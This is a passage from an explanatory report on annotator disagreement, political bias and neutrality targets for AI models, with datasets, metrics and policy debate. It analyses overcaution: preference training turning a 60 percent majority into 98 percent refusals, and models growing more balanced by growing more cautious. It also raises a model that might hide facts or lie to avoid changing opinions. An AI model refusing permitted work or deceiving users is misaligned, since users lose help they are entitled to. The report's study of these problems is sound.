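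Posts A and B from the earlier example had the same soft label, although only Post B divided the parties. Neither distance shows this difference, so the tester has to calculate the distance for each party separately.

Before doing that, a developer needs to know which groups to separate. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare agreement inside a group with agreement across its boundary:

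group association index = agreement within the group / agreement between members and non-members

An index above 1 means that a group's members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The YouTube figures from Pandita and colleagues imply an index of 1.2 for Democrats and 0.93 for Republicans. To test whether such a value could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculate the index after each shuffle. If random groups often produce a value as extreme as the real one, the group probably doesn't matter for that task.

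The index is a ratio, so it can be high even when raters hardly agree. For example, an alpha of 0.02 within a group and 0.01 across groups gives a score of 2. The index describes the raters rather than the classifier, so a developer can use it to decide whose labels to examine, but not as a replacement for the accuracy figures.

### Datasets built for the purpose

All these measures need many raters per item and information about who the raters are. Most labeled datasets have neither. Researchers have built several with both, but only one of those in the table recorded the raters' politics.

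| Dataset | Items | Raters | Ratings per item | Politics recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 173 | 60 to 70 | No |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 123 | 123 | No |
| DIVE | 1,000 prompts with images | 637 | About 32 | No |
| PluriHarms | 150 prompts | 100 | 100 | Yes |

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Raters for the larger of its two sets lived in India and the United States. Raters for the smaller set were all American and were recruited to balance age groups and four ethnic groups. Each rated every conversation in that set. The researchers later dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label.

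About 14 percent of the conversations in the smaller DICES set concerned politics, and one question was whether the chatbot had engaged with or played down a controversial topic. That set records annotators' ethnicity, gender and age. For the larger set, *SimBench* (2025) lists country, age, gender and education. Neither list includes political views, so researchers cannot use DICES to check whether conservatives and liberals disagree about when a chatbot has taken sides.

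Safety experts also labelled the smaller set, and they disagreed with the raters' majority on 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A classifier that matched the experts perfectly would therefore be 66 percent accurate when scored against the majority. The labels don't show whether the experts knew about risks that ordinary people missed or were applying a stricter policy than the public would choose.

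DICES also shows that the choice of measure can change which ethnic group appears to agree most. Latino raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but white raters agreed most as measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer.

DIVE covers AI-generated images, and its raters wrote the 5,372 comments described earlier, about frightening faces and harmful prompts. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited equal numbers of raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24. Differences between broad groups were modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher one than a man was 0.55.

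Small differences in average scores still changed some verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters would probably have passed.

The existing safety checks were also weakest on bias. Two image classifiers and a panel trained in safety policy all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, or 68 percent, compared with 35 percent of the violent images and 38 percent of the sexually explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues found that these checks missed many images that the study's diverse raters considered biased. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, though, because the researchers chose images on which the trained panel disagreed.

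*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful of these datasets for political questions, although it is small. It contains ratings from 100 Americans, who scored the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, and it records each rater's politics from very conservative to very liberal. Most of the prompts were borderline by design. Liberals tended to give lower ratings. This is compatible with the finding that Democrats want to remove more hate speech, because the prompts covered topics from crime to financial advice, and people can be stricter about insults without being stricter about those.

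Politics had little influence on the ratings. Ten traits of the annotators, including education and experience of online abuse, together explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27 percent.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models could predict each person's ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. When the guard model WildGuard gave yes-or-no verdicts, it was off by 0.403 on average, slightly worse than the 0.386 from random guessing. This is partly because a yes or no can't come close to a rating in the middle of the scale, and using the model's probabilities reduced the error to 0.364. GPT-4.1 was off by 0.263 with no examples. Giving it 100 average ratings reduced the error only to 0.254, while giving it 100 ratings from the person in question reduced it to 0.196, the best result but still an error of about 20 points out of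 100.

### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Competitions let researchers compare methods on the same data. In 2025, 15 teams submitted predictions to the third Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its two tasks. Task A was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and Task B was to predict the label each named annotator had given.

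The 2023 edition included datasets on hate speech and misogyny, but none of the four datasets in 2025 concerned harm. One held about 7,000 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. Another had 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, labelled ironic or not by a pool of 506 people. For the last two, the same four annotators judged how similar in meaning the questions in 500 pairs were, and whether the first sentence in each of another 500 pairs implied or contradicted the second.

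For Task A, the organisers used the Manhattan distance for categories and the Wasserstein distance for scales. These replaced cross-entropy, which earlier research had found to behave oddly as a score. For Task B, they scored categories by the error rate, which is the share of annotators whose label the system got wrong, and scales by the average size of the error divided by the length of the scale. Lower is better on every measure. The table compares the overall winner of both tasks, Opt-ICL, with a baseline that always gave the most common answer in the training data.

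| Dataset | Task A: Opt-ICL | Task A: baseline | Task B: Opt-ICL | Task B: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Similar questions | 1.200 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.362 |
| Implied sentences | 0.449 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.345 |

Opt-ICL is a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each competition dataset. It predicts a person's label from a prompt containing as many of that person's earlier labels as will fit. The runner-up, DeMeVa, gave a language model ten examples per annotator. Third-placed twinhter trained a much smaller model on every pairing of a text with an annotator, and beat both other systems on the two smallest datasets, with Task B scores of 0.080 and 0.124. On those datasets, all three systems used the explanations that annotators had written for their labels,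 which a moderation classifier wouldn't have.

All three also derived their Task A answers from predictions for individual annotators, which suggests that modelling individuals is a good way to model disagreement among them. Opt-ICL improved greatly when given annotators' past labels but barely changed when given their demographic details, which fits the earlier warning about the ecological fallacy. But another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model.

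The irony dataset is the closest of the four datasets to moderation, because hundreds of people each labelled a small part of it. It also had the smallest gains in Task B, where Opt-ICL's error rate was 28.9 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for the baseline. No other team did significantly better than the baseline on irony in that task.

In Task A, a distance of 0.422 on a yes-or-no question means that the predicted share was wrong by 21 percentage points on average. The winner may have been closer to the lowest achievable error than this suggests, because a typical reply had only about five annotators. Even a system that knew the whole pool's opinion would miss the split among those five by 13 to 19 points, for shares between 20 and 50 percent. The competition was easier than real moderation in one way, since every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli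 and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't test predictions for new annotators.

### Who chooses the groups

Choosing which groups get their own score is a political decision. A company that compares only men with women could truthfully report equal accuracy for both even if its classifier works poorly for one party's supporters. Adding party membership raises more questions, such as whether independents count as a group, or whether socialists and centrists belong in the same one. Aroyo and colleagues say they limited their categories to keep recruitment and analysis manageable, which is reasonable, but they left out politics.

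The shuffling test offers a partial answer, because it shows which of the recorded traits matter for a task, but it can't show whether unrecorded traits matter. Developers could also release each rater's labels and profile without names, so critics could calculate scores for groups the company hadn't considered. Grouping raters by how they label, as Belay and colleagues do, avoids choosing the traits in advance, but someone still has to choose the number of clusters.

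Dividing annotators into more groups also leaves fewer people in each. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for several languages and cultures, divided its 12 Indian annotators into three language groups of four. If one of the four calls every answer unsafe, the group's average rate of "unsafe" labels can't fall below 25 percent, however many answers they rate. Rating more answers makes the average more precise for those four people, but only adding raters can make the group more typical of Tamil or Hindi speakers.

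Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. Rastogi and colleagues calculated the group association index for 41 overlapping groups. Twelve of the values were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests, but only three were afterward: those for Black raters as a whole, Black millennials and Black members of Generation Z. A developer can handle this by choosing a few groups beforehand, recruiting enough people for each, and publishing the margin of error with every score.

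### Facts and threats

Raters sometimes disagree about questions that have a right answer. Suppose a post gives the wrong date for an election and 30 percent of raters believe it. By the Manhattan distance, a classifier that is certain the date is wrong would score worse than one that is 70 percent certain. The same problem arises if one party's supporters dismiss a real threat against an opponent as a joke. Testers should therefore keep factual claims and direct threats in a separate set, with one answer per item from people who have checked the facts and the context. They should use the measures of disagreement for the rest.

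The choice of method hardly matters for the plainest cases, because a classifier that got them wrong would fail by any of the measures. Li and colleagues included three obviously dangerous requests, including one about which skyscrapers a car bomb would easily destroy, and three harmless ones. The dangerous requests received an average rating of 92 out of 100, and the harmless ones received 7.

The remaining items are harder to sort. In the BeaverTails examples that most divided the model annotators, Oesterling and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misapplied instructions and others from differing values. Only items where annotators misapplied the instructions belong in the set with one right answer.

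HateXplain offers one way to tell them apart, because its annotators marked the words that led them to their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared pairs of annotators who had split between "hateful" and "offensive" on the same post. In 58 percent of these pairs, at least half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. Those annotators had evidently noticed the same things but drawn the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places. With only three annotators per post, however, nobody can tell whether they would draw the line in the same places again.

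## What standard an AI model should be trained to meet

A classifier's decision about a post affects the writer and the post's readers. If a developer trains a chatbot on the same labels, those labels affect what the chatbot tells everyone who raises the subject. The developer therefore needs an alignment target, the standard of behaviour that training is meant to produce. Annotators can't supply one for contested political speech because they disagree.

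### From a 60 percent majority to a 98 percent refusal rate

Labels can affect a chatbot through a filter on its training text, a grader or a reward model. A filter may barely change the political balance of the training text. In the base-rate example, the classifier would remove 108 of Camp A's 1,000 posts and 64 of Camp B's, and Camp A's posts would still make up 49 percent of what remained. But a filter that flags a slogan every time it appears also removes the news reports that quote it, so the finished model may have very little information about the slogan.

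In one training method, a grader scores a chatbot's answers against written rules. Anthropic developed a version called Constitutional AI, partly because human raters struggle to keep up as answers grow longer and more numerous. An AI model gives the feedback instead, using a list of principles. The current list is a long document called Claude's constitution, which Claude also uses to write synthetic training data. Annotators' politics matter less with this method, but the AI grader may have picked up a political lean from its own training text.

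A reward model learns from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts their choices into scores, written r:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a user asks for ten slogans in the style of the courthouse post, and 60 percent of annotators prefer a refusal to a list of slogans. To fit this split, the refusal's score must be higher than the list's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

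A gap of 0.41 is only another way of writing 60 percent. The exaggeration comes in the next step, when training pushes the chatbot toward higher-scoring answers. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiply it by a number, β. The ideal result of this training is

odds of refusing after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

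If the original model refused half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of refusing become e^4.05, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model refuses about 98 percent of the time.

| Annotators who prefer a refusal | Refusal rate with β = 1 | Refusal rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

With β at 1, a model that initially refused half the time would reproduce the annotators' split. With β at 0.1, it would nearly always do what the majority wanted, and a user would have no sign that four in ten annotators disagreed. A different starting point changes this result only somewhat. A model that initially refused 10 percent of the time would still end up refusing 87 percent of the time.

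Real training can fall well short of these figures, because developers often end it early and the reward model has to extrapolate to prompts that nobody compared. Still, the calculation shows how much the panel's makeup can matter. On a request that divides the parties 90 to 10, like Post B, a balanced panel splits evenly and the chatbot refuses half the time. If two thirds of the panel come from the party that favours refusing, 63 percent of the panel prefers refusal and the chatbot refuses more than 99 percent of the time.

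### Preference training as an election

A chatbot can usually answer in more than two ways, and then it's less obvious which group of annotators will get the answer it prefers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of "hidden context", which is information that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as their party. They proved that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to each of the others. Borda count is also an old voting rule, so results about elections apply.

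Suppose 100 annotators compare three responses to a request for an essay in favour of lifting the ban on Palestine Action.

| Annotators | Favourite | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Essay | Balanced overview | Refusal |
| 40 | Balanced overview | Refusal | Essay |

The essay beats each alternative 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.60. The overview gets 40 percent against the essay but 100 percent against the refusal, so its Borda count is 0.70. The reward model therefore ranks the overview highest, although most annotators prefer the essay.

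That compromise is fragile, though many people would call it sensible. If the developer had left the refusal out of the comparisons, the essay would have won. The 60 annotators could also make the essay win by pretending to prefer a refusal to the overview, which would lower the overview's score to 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to misreport. Doing so would take some coordination, which is hard for strangers doing piecework but easier for an organised campaign that rates answers in a public app.

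*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of such results, concludes that every method of training on preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. It also repeats a caution about the comparison with elections, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce endless variations and changes as the developer collects more data.

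Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority a little and hurts the students who need the money a lot. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences would give more influence to the people with the most extreme ones.

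One proposal for handling disagreement among annotators is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. Researchers tested it on data in which some annotators had rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version of the new model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so on 13 percent. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was only slightly lower, at 66 percent instead of 68. A wide range could also alert a developer that annotators are split along political lines. But scoring by the low end penalises any answer that some group strongly dislikes, so on political questions it could favour bland answers and refusals.

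### The majority view and the written rule

A developer choosing the target deliberately has several options, which lead to different answers to a question such as "Was Britain right to ban Palestine Action?" Suppose that 60 percent of the British public think it was.

A model that followed the majority view would say yes. The case for this target is that it gives everyone an equal vote and offends the fewest people, and a developer can measure it with an ordinary poll. Its main problem is that a permanent minority would lose every time, however strong its arguments. A chatbot with users in a hundred countries also has no single majority to follow, and opinion on the ban may differ considerably in Dublin.

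A written rule might tell the model to explain a ban on an organisation without giving an opinion. Users can read such a rule, complain about it and, if it is applied consistently, predict what the model will do. But consistency doesn't make a rule fair. "Never say anything favourable about a banned organisation" is just as easy to apply consistently, and it would let the Home Office decide what the model may say.

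### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues object to training on average preferences because it treats human variation as noise, and they define three alternatives.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. If asked about the ban, the model would present the arguments about damage to military equipment and about criminalising protest. That helps people who want to make up their own minds. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) is one of several attempts to build such a model. It trains a single small model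 to do what an earlier system did by combining the outputs of several models.

Someone has to decide how much support a view needs to fall within the window. If the threshold is a tenth of the population, the model leaves out a view held by 8 percent, even if that 8 percent is the group the question is about. If the threshold is too low, the model presents a fringe claim as one side of a serious debate. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models are bad at this. The approach also requires giving several answers, which a guard model that must either allow or block a request can't do.

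A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user or operator requests. A trade union and a conservative think tank could both use it to draft arguments, and neither would have to accept the other's assumptions. The developer still has to decide which perspectives to exclude. The model may also reduce a group to a stereotype, as partisan personas seem to do. A user who only ever requests their own side's view may never see a good argument against it.

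A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. It would approve of the ban in 60 percent of conversations and condemn it in the other 40. This suits a model that stands in for survey respondents or predicts how annotators will split. It makes less sense for a chatbot that people ask for advice, since two people could ask the same question and get opposite answers by chance. Harmful opinions would also appear as often as people hold them. Preference training moves models strongly away from this target, as the jump from 60 to 98 percent shows. Sorensen and colleagues also report early evidence that standard alignment methods make models less representative.

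### An answer that both sides call fair

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes judging an answer by asking the people who disagree. His standard, "maximum equal approval", is the answer that the largest possible share of each side would say fairly includes their perspective, provided the share is the same on every side. A developer could find it by surveying supporters and opponents of the ban about several drafts:

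| | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Draft 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Draft 3 | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Draft 1 does best with the public as a whole because supporters of the ban outnumber opponents, but Stray's rule selects Draft 2. Stray's rule and the bridging rule in Community Notes both give a larger side no extra weight. But under Stray's rule, people judge only whether an answer represents them fairly, so opponents of the ban can approve of a text that also contains the argument for it.

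Stray objects to a chatbot changing people's political opinions when it does so by manipulation, such as leaving out important information. He rejects the simpler target of a chatbot that never changes anyone's political opinions. In an experiment he cites, conversations with several language models moved voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, though nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train that effect away, but the training would reward the model for stopping people from changing their minds, even for good reasons, and the model might hide facts or lie to do it.

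The weakness of equal approval is that people may call an answer unfair because it includes a true fact that embarrasses their side, so a draft could win by leaving out awkward facts about everyone. Someone also has to decide how many sides there are, and a religious minority with its own view of a dispute may not belong to either main side. Stray offers the method as a democratic default for cases where nobody has better information, and doesn't claim that it always gives the ideal answer.

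### Human rights as a standard

A human-rights standard would take its rules from treaties, whereas the other candidates depend on what people think or what a company writes. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a listed purpose, such as national security or other people's rights. A chatbot that refused to criticise the King of Thailand because of Thai law, as some did in the Oversight Board's study, would fail this standard unless the restriction met that test.

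The treaty is less useful when rights conflict. One of its articles requires countries to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites violence, hostility or discrimination. The United States joined with a reservation to that article because of its own free-speech protections. The article doesn't mention hatred based on political opinion, although the treaty elsewhere forbids discrimination over it. British judges applied the same law to the ban on Palestine Action and reached opposite conclusions. A chatbot that consulted human-rights law would therefore still have to take a side or explain the dispute.

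A human-rights standard can also conflict with pluralism. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions that they thought a model should simply answer. GPT-4o did so for 65 percent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 69 percent and avoided another 17 percent. Claude's answers would be wrong by a human-rights standard but correct by the Overton standard if enough people rejected the right in question.

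### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues argue that none of these targets can be fully neutral. Any idea of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, and doing nothing tends to help whoever is stronger. Nobody can check neutrality directly, because a model's effects on politics are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hard to know. Training data and human feedback also add bias, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

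Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback. A model can refuse a political question, but this may keep a minority from learning its rights. It can answer indirectly, though even "The current allocation for K-12 education is 30%" may sound like approval of the figure. It can present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Across many conversations, it can treat all users alike, mirror each user's own leaning, or publish its biases and let users choose. The eighth approach leaves individual models biased and relies on a sufficiently varied market of models, which Fisher and colleagues say doesn't exist yet because most models lean liberal.

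The argument that neutrality is impossible is convincing against a model that claims to be neutral by every standard at once, but weaker against narrower claims. For example, we can test whether a model writes equally good essays for and against a tax, even if the choice of that test reflects somebody's values. Fisher and colleagues accept this much when they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

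### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Neither company has adopted a single target from this list. Anthropic wants Claude to earn a reputation for fairness among people of all political leanings, which resembles Stray's standard. Under the constitution, Claude should by default provide balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives. Businesses that build on Claude can change these defaults within limits. On ethics more broadly, Anthropic concedes that its approach is "not fully neutral" and says it aims for value judgments that a wide range of people can be comfortable with.

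OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can't override its hard rules, which mostly concern physical harm and lawbreaking. Objectivity is a default that users can change only by explicit instruction, so that a model doesn't drift toward someone's politics because of the tone of a conversation. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

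The public has some influence on these rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the Spec and changed parts of it. It also collects comments through feedback forms. But OpenAI's staff approve the final text, and the survey included too few people from most countries to show how views differ between political camps within them.

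### How the companies test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. The immigration questions, for instance, include one about why the country funds "racist border militarization" and one with a complaint about an invasion. A model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

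OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models that replaced them scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual answers showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of the political answers could be biased. GPT-5 itself graded the answers using OpenAI's own idea of objectivity, so the test measures how closely the models follow the company's standard.

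Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped equally with both. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The comparison isn't quite fair to every model, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their usual system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the results.

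Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 percent of their even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. High agreement between the models suggests that they grade consistently, but they may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite but never did what the user had asked.

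Anthropic also trains for the result it measures. In what it calls character training, it rewards Claude for answers that fit certain traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, which is a demanding standard because some accurate statements sound partisan. Other traits include respecting traditional values alongside progressive ones.

Neither test measures whether people on both sides find the answers fair, although Anthropic promises something close to that in its constitution. Andrew Hall, a political economist, and two coauthors did ask users. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business, they found that people overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt produces answers that more of them trust. Trust is only a partial guide, since an answer can become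 more popular by becoming vaguer. But users' perceptions are still evidence that can't be obtained from a grading model.

### Consistency training

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that both kinds of test miss bias in how a model words its answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to criticise particular laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible on its own, and a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

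One benchmark uses 50 pairs of topics, such as Obama and Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights, and requests the same kind of praise or criticism for both topics in a pair. A grading model checks the two answers for 38 techniques, including selective caveats and uneven demands for evidence, to produce a "sentiment consistency" score. A separate "helpfulness consistency" score rates how fully the model did what the user asked. A model can do well on sentiment alone by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness alone by writing propaganda for whoever asks.

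To train a model on both measures, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer for each sentiment topic. The reward was highest for answers midway between the two and was multiplied by a helpfulness score, so a balanced refusal earned nothing. For other prompts, the reward depended on helpfulness alone. About 1,000 prompts were enough to greatly change Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba.

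| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, before | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, after | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model's lead on the first two measures isn't surprising, because its training rewarded answers using the same list of techniques as those measures, and the other models weren't trained this way. Its result on Anthropic's test is better evidence, since other researchers wrote those prompts. The table also shows how much the results depend on the test. Before training, the Qwen model matched DeepSeek's much larger model for even-handedness, but its wording was the most lopsided of all the models.

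The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the grader rates each answer separately and the researchers average the ratings. A model that helped one side fully and refused the other would score the same as one that half-helped both. Only the sentiment measure compares the two sides directly.

Phan and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to the prompts of Claude models. Sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much, so the models apparently became more balanced by becoming more cautious.

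Choosing the pairs involves political judgment. Treating Obama and Reagan alike seems reasonable, but if one movement has been more violent than another, describing both in identical words would mislead. The sample answers all came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its left-leaning samples were more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be too far left. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that the midpoint on an issue may not be a position most people would agree on. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before making recommendations. The benchmark covers mostly American topics, and it tests single answers, so it can't detect a slant that builds up over a long conversation.

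### Federal rules on ideological bias in the United States

The companies have been working on this under political pressure. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025 the president had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when users want facts, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them.

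The order covers only government purchases. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and to request documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

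Supporters can reasonably say that the government shouldn't buy a tool that quietly favours one party, and that the order lets developers disclose a slant instead of eliminating it. Critics can point out that the order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause of the president's opponents, and that it names no conservative counterpart. An agency that tested only for that example could buy a model with the opposite slant and call it neutral.

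On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed that companies may break federal law if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives" (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). Under the proposal, training a chatbot to avoid discriminating against particular groups could also be a violation. The proposal singles out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

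The FTC argues that companies advertise their chatbots as helpful, so customers expect the most accurate answers available, and a developer who secretly steers the answers toward some other goal deceives them. Phan and colleagues' results lend this some support, since users can't easily spot a slant from one answer. But the argument depends on secrecy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish the rules they train their models to follow.

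In *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC's proposed AI policy statement doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived customer. He also argues that it ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech, including one that gave video games full First Amendment protection. Fisher and colleagues similarly read the Court's 2024 NetChoice ruling as protecting companies' decisions about content. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the statement because the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Comments were due July 31, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). The statement was still a proposal when the Electronic Frontier Foundation published its appeal on August 3.

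The proposal also needs a way to distinguish steering from ordinary training. All chatbot developers steer their models, and consistency training would count as steering toward a political midpoint. An accuracy rule works for the date of an election but is harder to apply when the government is a party to the dispute. For example, the president declared in an order that antifa is a domestic terrorist organisation. If a user asked whether it is one, a chatbot could accurately reply that American law has no procedure for designating such organisations. The FTC would then have to decide which answer customers were entitled to expect.
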